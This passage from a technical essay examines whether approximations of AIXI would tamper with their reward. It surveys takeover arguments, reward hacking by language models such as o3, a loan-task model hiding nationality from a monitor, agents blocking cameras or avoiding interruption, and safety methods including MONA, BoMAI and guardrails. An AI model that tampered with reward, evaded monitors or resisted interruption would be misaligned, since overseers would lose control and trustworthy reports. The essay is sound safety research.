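Action-conditional CTW leaves out the same factor, because it never updates its counts on the agent's own actions. AIXI does too, because its programs do not have to predict actions. The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence by design, but in the lever game the action is no longer connected to the best lever once the expert is gone.

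Neither more search nor more recordings of the expert can correct this error. For neural networks, Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the network predicts the expert's action and then takes an action of its own. The expert then reveals what he would have done at that point, and training adjusts the prediction towards his answer. This requires the expert to be available throughout training. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from fixed recordings alone.

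Language models face this problem because they learn from text by people who knew things that the text does not state. A model that invents a fact can treat its own sentence as evidence that the fact is true. The effect is small if later observations reveal the truth, as when a program's output shows that a guess about the code was wrong. Conditioning on actions is also harmless if they depended only on information that the model can see. Records of a model's own attempts at a task meet this condition if they include everything it saw, so training on them can teach it what its actions cause.

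## Would an approximate AIXI tamper with its reward?

An agent with an accurate model can still fail to do its intended task. Its reward has to reach it through some physical process, such as a person pressing a button or a program counting correct answers, and the agent may be able to interfere with that process. *Reward tampering* means gaining reward through such interference instead of doing the task. AIXI's equation adds up the rewards in its percepts and contains nothing about the task they are meant to reward.

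In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would probably tamper, with catastrophic results. Their argument depends on six assumptions, and MC-AIXI-CTW did not meet several of them in its test problems.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. The box removes the problem of a badly chosen goal, because its number is right by assumption.

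The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The reward is the number on the box under the *distal model* and the number the camera captures under the *proximal model*. These numbers have always agreed, so Bayesian updating has never changed the hypotheses' relative weights. The same ambiguity arises if a person types in ratings as the reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume that:

1. the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would;
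2. it plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information that could bring more reward later;
3. its prior does not overwhelmingly favour the distal model;
4. testing the two models costs little;
5. some course of action would give the agent lasting control over the signal;
6. a sufficiently capable agent can defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

To test the models, the agent could hold a card with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the card, which would refute the distal model. The agent would then get the most reward by fixing the camera's reading at 1 and preventing anything, including people, from changing it. Each extra precaution makes continued reward slightly more likely, so a pure reward maximiser has no reason to stop adding them. Cohen expects a conflict over resources, because people need energy to grow food and the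 agent would use it to secure its reward. In an article for The Decoder, he and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

Cohen does not expect a weaker agent to tamper openly, because people would notice and switch it off. If he is right, good behaviour by an agent that cannot resist its operators is little evidence that an agent able to resist them would also behave well.

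The operators could try to teach the agent the difference by holding up the card themselves and pressing a button that cancels the reward. But a slightly amended proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button, would still fit what the agent observes. Cohen thinks many such complications might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to find out whether they do.

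### When a test is worth its cost

The agent's prior and horizon determine whether a test increases its expected reward. Suppose doing the task gives a reward of 0.8 per step. If the agent instead spends a step holding up a card that reads 1, it receives 1 under the proximal model and 0 under the distal one. If the proximal model is right, the agent can keep the card in place and receive 1 on every remaining step.

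Let $p$ be the weight of the proximal model and $m$ the number of steps left. The test gains $0.2m$ if the proximal model is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile when

$$0.2\,m\,p>0.8\,(1-p).$$

If the proximal model takes $k$ more bits to describe than the distal one, AIXI's prior makes it $2^k$ times less likely. The condition then becomes $m>4\cdot2^k$.

| Extra bits in the proximal model | The test pays if more than this many steps are left |
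|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 4,096 |
| 100 | about $5\times10^{30}$ |

Cohen gives chess as a case where the assumption about the prior fails. "I get reward when I win" is a short hypothesis. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates the game, and a way to interfere with that computer through chess moves. An agent that works with computers and cameras has to model them anyway, so its proximal model may take only a few extra bits.

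With a short horizon, the reward an agent gives up to run a test is large relative to what it can gain, so the assumption that tests sacrifice little reward is weaker. Cohen agrees that an agent that counts only its next few rewards should not behave as the argument predicts.

### The delusion box

In an earlier thought experiment from *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), agents modelled on AIXI can tamper from the start because they have access to a *delusion box*, a device that lets them set their own inputs. The paper compares four agents that respectively seek reward, a fixed goal, accurate predictions and knowledge.

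*Delusion box*, an article on LessWrong, explains why the reward seeker uses the box. Its utility depends only on its inputs, so it replaces them with inputs that signal the maximum reward, regardless of the effect on the outside world. An agent that wants accurate predictions also has a reason to use the box, because the box can supply inputs that are easy to predict. A knowledge seeker has no such reason, since it learns nothing new about the world from inputs it has chosen itself.

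Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They find that, under reasonable conditions, the reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because once it controls its reward, the remaining threat is damage to its code. Of the four agents, only the knowledge seeker behaves entirely as expected.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites this work for the claim that AIXI eventually degenerates into "reward hijacking" and so cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. That outcome is not certain under every prior, because a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from trying almost anything, including a delusion box.

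### Do trained agents pursue reward at all?

The most far-reaching reply is that training does not produce agents that plan for reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, which need not be about reward. He mainly discusses model-free policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without predicting their consequences.

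Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but nothing has reinforced plans to press it. The robot may even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about the button instead of the rubbish.

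Turner also rejects the argument that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Such selection equally favours agents that want something correlated with reward in training, such as clearing up rubbish. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet most people do not make it their overriding goal.

Turner rejects one of the six assumptions, that the agent's choices depend on hypotheses about the source of its reward. An agent could know where its reward comes from and not act on that knowledge.

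Cohen has two answers. First, a capable agent has to work out new goals as it acts. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, for example, must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should achieve, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Second, he considers evolution a poor guide because it is so slow and selects only among lives that people have lived. It has had little time to adapt people to a world with sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a learned world model could test policies in imagined situations and discard those that earn less reward.

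Turner accepts that AIXI itself would seize control of its reward, except in special cases such as a constant reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no evidence that real trained agents become more like AIXI as they improve. A later discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, notes that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. The discussion asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones do.

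Whether an approximate AIXI would tamper with its reward probably depends on how it chooses its actions. If MC-AIXI-CTW's model predicts that tampering will bring more reward within the horizon, the agent will choose to tamper, given enough search. A model-free policy doesn't search this way, though a sufficiently capable one may learn to do something similar. Turner's reply is therefore more convincing for policies trained without a planner than for the agents most closely modelled on AIXI.

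Another reply is that several powerful AI systems could stop one another from gaining lasting control of their rewards. Cohen expects them to cooperate instead. For example, a system that deflects comets would protect all their rewards. This answer assumes that the other systems are reward maximisers too, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who agrees with Turner.

### An agent outside its own world

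AIXI can represent a world in which someone covers its camera, because its programs can describe any computable link between its actions and its rewards. It has more trouble representing damage to itself, because its equation assumes that it will choose the best action in every future cycle, whatever happens to the computer running it.

Suppose an agent can overheat its processor for a bonus of 2, but the damage will make it act at random from then on. In each of the next ten cycles, one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. AIXI values overheating at $2+10=12$ because it assumes it will always pull the better lever. The average total reward is actually $2+5=7$, which is less than the 10 it would earn by leaving the processor alone.

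Complete destruction is easier to represent, because AIXI's mixture includes programs in which every reward is 0 after a certain action. But the agent has never experienced its own destruction, so it has to infer the danger from other events. AIXI might therefore protect the camera that reports its reward and still wreck the computer that chooses its actions. Ring and Orseau's result about survival depends on the added assumption that the agent's code is part of the environment.

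Memory raises a similar problem. AIXI always has a perfect record of its history, but a real agent stores its memories in the world, where other things can alter them. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that in some environments an agent with alterable memory can behave optimally only by acting at random. A real agent must also be smaller than its world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent simulated inside its environment is limited by its own capacity in how well it can keep adapting, whereas AIXI has no such limit.

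The most direct way to treat AIXI as part of its world is to have its programs predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Researchers have usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) analyse the resulting agent, which they call *joint AIXI*, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

Wyeth and Hutter's main negative result concerns a trivial environment in which each percept repeats the agent's action. AIXI's usual mixture includes a program for this rule. If that program's prior weight is 1/1,024, the mixture assigns the correct percepts at least this probability however long the agent runs, so its total log-loss never exceeds 10 bits. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture assigns the correct percepts a probability that falls to zero, so its total log-loss grows without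 limit.

In the joint mixture, a program gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts percepts badly. Action-conditional CTW avoids this problem because its weights change only according to how well percepts are predicted.

The proof lets an adversary choose a sequence of actions that no program can generate. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so the usual guarantees do not cover them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so the theorem does not show that the agent would behave badly in practice.

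The universal mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also show that if the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to one, its predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

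None of these theorems covers damage to the agent's hardware, so the argument that AIXI would overheat its processor remains informal. Wyeth and Hutter prefer agents that use reflective oracles to predict themselves. This approach resolves the difficulties described in their paper but still assumes unlimited computing power.

### Tampering in small worlds

MC-AIXI-CTW had no opportunity to tamper with its reward in its nine test problems. A simulator computed every reward, and the agent could not change that computation by moving in a maze or betting in a card game. Its behaviour on these problems is therefore no evidence that it would refrain from tampering if it could.

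Its limits would also have hidden some forms of tampering. It looked at most 12 steps ahead, but in the card example the test is worthwhile only if more than 16 steps are left, even when the proximal model is just two bits longer than the distal one. Its context trees also could not work out from general knowledge that covering a camera would change the reward.

But these limits do not reliably prevent tampering. Suppose someone added a switch to the cheese maze that fixed the reward at its maximum. The agent would probably press it at some point during random exploration. The trees would then predict high rewards after a press, and the search would lead the agent back whenever it could reach the switch within its eight-step horizon. The agent would not need a hypothesis about where its reward came from, so this case does not require the first assumption of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne.

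AIXIjs, John Aslanides's set of browser demonstrations of small AIXI approximations, includes a grid world where one square lets the agent alter its own sensor so that every later reward reads as the maximum. The reward-maximising agent goes to that square. This shows that a planner will choose tampering if its model predicts the benefit, but not that an agent would invent a way to tamper, because the designer put the square there.

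To detect this kind of failure, experimenters need a measure of success that the agent cannot influence. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a performance score hidden from the agent. It includes the problem of *reward gaming*, in which an agent can earn reward without doing what the designers intended.

An agent can earn reward without doing the intended task, even if it never touches the reward mechanism. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting reward by circling, made no progress along the track and lost the race. A better reward function could have prevented this. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that careful designers could always avoid the problem. In his thought experiment, the box specifies the goal perfectly,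 but the agent still has a reason to cover the camera.

### Reward hacking by language models

*Reward hacking* covers both tampering with a reward and exploiting a badly designed one. METR, which evaluates AI models, measured it in language models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning, cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked, the models showed that they knew users did not want them to cheat.

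These findings support part of the argument about AIXI. Trained models can distinguish a task from the signal used to measure success, and they sometimes pursue the signal. But cheating on a single task is very different from planning to control one's reward permanently, and METR's results do not show that the models had such plans.

They also do not settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner. An evaluation normally does not train the model, so a high score brings it no reward. A model that pursues the score anyway may have learned to satisfy graders because doing so coincided with reward in training, as Turner's account allows. This is not very reassuring, because the model would then have learned something closer to Cohen's proximal signal than to the task.

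Turner's definition of a *reward optimiser* suggests a more direct test: whether the agent reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A model that cheats on a difficult problem has not faced that choice, because an honest attempt might have neither completed the task nor earned reward.

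## Do safety methods designed for AIXI work in approximations?

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep a powerful reward maximiser from tampering with its reward or causing other disasters. Many of the proofs that these methods work assume an exact Bayesian mixture, which a trained network does not have. Some methods work without the mixture, and one of these has succeeded in experiments with language models, but others lose their guarantee. Penalising the agent for departing from human behaviour, a popular method, can fail even when the mixture is exact.

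### Pessimism and a mentor

AIXI averages an action's value over all the environments it considers possible. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that considers the worst case instead. The agent collects environment models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

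For example, suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the agent has three models of lever B. They predict rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and have weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. B's average reward is 0.88, so AIXI would pull B. With $\beta=0.9$, the pessimistic agent needs only the first two models, because their weights sum to 0.95. B's worst case is then 0.8, so this agent pulls B too. With $\beta=0.96$, the agent also has to include the third model. B's worst case falls to 0, and the agent pulls A.

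Because such an agent avoids anything new, it has a *mentor*, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. In each cycle, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to compute how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

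The main theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

Here $w_E$ is the prior weight of a "threat" model, which matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the dogmatic prior, nothing the agent experiences before $E$ can refute this model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the threat model stays among those the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0.

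Here the caution is useful, and the mentor limits how much reward the agent loses by being cautious. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The designers do not have to define which events are bad, as long as the mentor never causes them.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the threat model has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that hold all but a hundred-millionth of its posterior weight. First letting the mentor act alone for a long time would help, because it raises the weight of the true model.

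The theorem assumes that the agent's model class contains the true environment and a threat model for every event the designers want to avoid. An ensemble of ten networks cannot include a separate threat model for every possible catastrophe. If all ten learned from the same data, they may also all wrongly predict that an untried action is safe. The penalty that Chen and colleagues applied where their networks disagreed is a practical method similar to pessimism, but it does not protect against a mistake that all the networks share. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with a very simple model class.

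### An agent limited to one episode

An agent has less reason to seize control of its reward if it can't benefit within the period it plans for. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* uses this idea to design an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximises reward only for the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends first and its remaining rewards are set to 0. The rewards BoMAI is maximising are therefore already fixed by the time its actions can affect the outside world.

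This argument has a gap, because the rewards are stored in the computer's memory. BoMAI could trick the operator into starting a process that later changes the stored numbers. This plan makes sense under a version of Cohen's proximal model in which the reward is whatever the memory eventually contains.

The remedy is a prior that penalises models for the memory they use *during* an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate the outside world during the episode, whereas a harmless model can wait to update its simulation of the outside world until between episodes. If each additional memory cell divides a model's prior weight by ten, a model that needs ten more cells starts with a ten-billionth of the prior weight it would otherwise have.

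By the theorem, BoMAI will probably settle on harmless models and keep using them if the penalty is severe enough. The theorem assumes that the true environment is in the model class and that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for the second assumption is only suggestive. Among successful agents on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, memory use increased with environment size.

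*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, makes only informal claims about BoMAI's behaviour before it settles on harmless models, and acknowledges that BoMAI is not practical. A neural network trained in the same room would have the same short episodes, but ordinary training does not penalise the memory it uses to simulate the outside world, so it could still learn the wrong model of its reward.

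### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar restriction to trained networks. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an *approval* score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

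$$\text{ordinary: } r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\cdots\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_t+\text{approval}_t$$

A MONA agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The proof uses only the structure of the training objective, so it doesn't require a mixture or a correct world model. The agent does have an incentive to make the overseer approve of its present action.

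The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments:

- In a *programming task*, a language model first writes tests and then code that has to pass them. It gets reward for correct tests, even if they cover little of the problem. With ordinary training it learned to write tests that were trivially easy to pass, and its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA it earned less reward in training but wrote better code.
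- In a *loan task*, a language model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then makes a decision based on the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicts the right decision, while cash flow does so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It evaded a monitor and beat the best score possible without using nationality. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
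- In a *grid world*, the agent gets a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this happen. An agent trained with a long enough horizon blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both into the hole. The MONA agent pushes in one box and stops.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the copy responded to those signals.

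MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A model trained with MONA also can't easily discover good strategies that the overseer fails to understand, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a mistake. Because of this second limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

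### Interruptions and how the agent learns

An operator who can stop an agent has some protection against its mistakes, but the agent may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

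Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as though no more will come. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, update the value of an action towards these targets:

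$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state. Q-learning assumes that the robot will take its best action once it is outside, so it values the trip at about 1 even if a person often intervenes. Sarsa uses the next action the robot actually takes, even when it is forced, so it values the trip at about 0.5. Q-learning is safely interruptible if the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and the agent keeps exploring. Sarsa is not, but it becomes safely interruptible if its target replaces the forced action with one drawn from its own policy.

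AIXI is a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it stops exploring in some environments. Orseau and Armstrong instead adapt Lattimore and Hutter's weakly asymptotically optimal agent, and prove that the adapted agent is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. The agent must ignore some interruptions in order to explore. At time $t$, an interruption takes effect with probability at most $1-1/\ln(t+1)$, so after a million steps interruptions would still fail at least 7% of the time.

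In approximations of AIXI, the details of the algorithm matter more than the quality of the world model. MC-AIXI-CTW should resemble Q-learning, because its search looks for the best action at every future step and its context trees do not learn to predict actions. Self-AIXI should resemble Sarsa, because it predicts its future behaviour from its past actions, including those it was forced to take.

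*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that we can't reliably tell whether a method is safe by whether it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy, but one generalisation of Sarsa is *on-policy* and ends up behaving the same way. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and include the policy-gradient methods common in training language models, can easily be made safe.

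### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers often limit how much reinforcement learning changes a language model by penalising departures from a *base policy*, usually the model as it was after learning to predict human text. They measure how far the agent $\pi$ departs from this base policy $\xi$, which imitates people, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\xi)$.

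An agent that always does something the imitator would do with probability $2^{-20}$ diverges from the imitator by 20 bits. If the imitator gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite. A limit on the divergence from a trusted human would therefore rule out anything the human would never do.

However, $\xi$ only approximates the human. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. Suppose a human never presses a certain button, but the imitator assigns a 0.1% probability to pressing it. An agent that also presses it 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the human. Training makes the imitator assign high probability to what the human does, but doesn't force it to rule out everything else.

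Their main theorem shows that the gap can be large enough to permit almost any reward-maximising plan. For example, an imitator might learn from a clerk's records, all from before 2030. One hypothesis is that the clerk will carry on as before. Another is that the clerk works normally until 2030 and then does whatever maximises the agent's reward. The second hypothesis is absurd, but no record contradicts it. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, a Bayesian imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight, however many of these records the imitator has seen.

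An agent that waits until 2030 can adopt this second policy for a total of about 20 bits. The divergence is a one-off cost, because once the agent has made the switch, the imitator's absurd hypothesis predicts its later actions perfectly. In general, after some unprecedented event $E$, there is a policy with a value above any chosen target $v$ below the maximum, and its divergence from the imitator over the agent's whole life is less than

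$$K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for the agent's objective, which is very short if the objective is to add up rewards. $K(E)$ is the length of a program that recognises the event. The search for a good policy also needs a number, the target multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave the history $h$. The third term is the description length of that number, and a suitable choice of $v$ can keep it small. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search.

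More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly, as the data increases, than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe limit therefore has to stay tight even for an imitator with an enormous amount of data.

Other measures of departure from the base policy can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If the limit applies to this distance, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even if the base policy is the trusted human.

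### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and the agent, whose base policy was also Mixtral, played the teacher. A second program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and this score was the agent's reward. The experiments capped the agent's total divergence over a 256-token conversation at either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

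The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher often led to an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty messages take up little space, so the agent could collect many of these rewards. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent established the pattern. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

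A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would meet a student's remarks with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
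|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

With the same total divergence budget, silence was as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Developers should therefore limit the total divergence rather than the average per token.

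The experiment supports part of the theory. The agent found a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, silence, and kept to it after incurring the penalty once. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple enough to incur only a small penalty. The evidence comes from seven training runs on one task, and the researchers discarded one run because the agent had learned too little.

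This method is unsafe even with the exact mixture, whereas the others become unsafe when a network replaces it. A trained imitator adds further errors in rare situations, which Li and Teng's bound allows.

### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair replaces the imitator's average with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human for help with the remaining probability. In this example, the two hypotheses have equal weight:

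| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Go right | 0.1 | 0.399 | 0.2495 | 0.1 |
| Cut the power | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

An agent with the Bayesian imitator as its base policy could cut the power by diverging from that policy by 11 bits. No finite divergence would be enough if the base policy were the pessimistic imitator.

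If the true description of the human is in the plausible set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. An agent's divergence from the human is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so limiting divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the human. Cohen and colleagues show that the true description stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the threshold for excluding hypotheses is below $\delta$ times the true description's prior weight.

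The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which also argues that events extremely unlikely under the human's policy remain unlikely under the imitator's. The probability of asking for help goes to zero, and the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. That still allows a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, for example, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

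Cohen and colleagues could not test the repair because they knew of no tractable way to approximate it. An ensemble of networks might approximate the plausible set, but they hesitate to recommend using one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all relevant hypotheses. They also expect the restriction to reduce performance somewhat, because it prevents the agent from acting in radically inhuman ways that might work better.

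### Scientist AI: a predictor without a goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI with no goal, called *Scientist AI*. It has a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and a second component that answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. This design uses the mixture from AIXI's equation without the maximisation.

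One of its uses would be as a *guardrail* for other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. Because Bayesian methods never rule anything out, the guardrail would keep giving some weight to theories in which an untried action is dangerous, which is an advantage here.

A predictor can also affect the world through its predictions, for example by publishing an election forecast that changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. They also argue that more computing power should make the system both safer and more accurate, because it would bring the system closer to the single optimal solution of its training objective.

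Li and Teng's result implies that being close to the optimum on average may not be enough. A guardrail matters most for unprecedented actions, where large errors are likely.

A planner can also search for the guardrail's mistakes, as adversaries did with KataGo. If a guardrail wrongly approves 0.1% of harmful plans, and its errors on different plans are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

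Users of the predictor could also reintroduce a goal. Someone who asks it to rank a million plans by expected profit, and then carries out the top-ranked one, has built an agent around it. The proposal therefore also depends on which questions people ask and what they do with the answers.

### What each method needs from the learned model

The table sorts the methods by what their safety arguments require.

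| Requirement | Methods | With a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on how the agent learns or acts | MONA, safe interruptibility, a KL limit relative to the trusted human | The argument does not need a mixture |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Scientist AI as a guardrail | The method works only where the estimated probabilities are accurate, including for unfamiliar actions |
| The truth among the hypotheses | Pessimistic agent, pessimistic imitator, BoMAI | The proof no longer applies unless the learned models include the truth |

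A KL limit relative to the human belongs in the first row only in principle, because developers have recordings of what people did, but not the probabilities behind their choices. Once they use a learned imitator instead, the method needs the pessimistic repair and moves to the last row. BoMAI's sealed room and short episodes limit the agent's incentives without a mixture, but the proof that the agent will understand those limits requires a mixture.

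The methods also protect against different dangers. MONA can work with today's networks. It removes the incentive for multi-step plans that the overseer would not approve, but it can't stop a single disastrous action that the overseer mistakenly rewards. The pessimistic agent is designed to avoid such an action even if nobody has thought to forbid it, but this works only if at least one of its hypotheses makes the action look dangerous.
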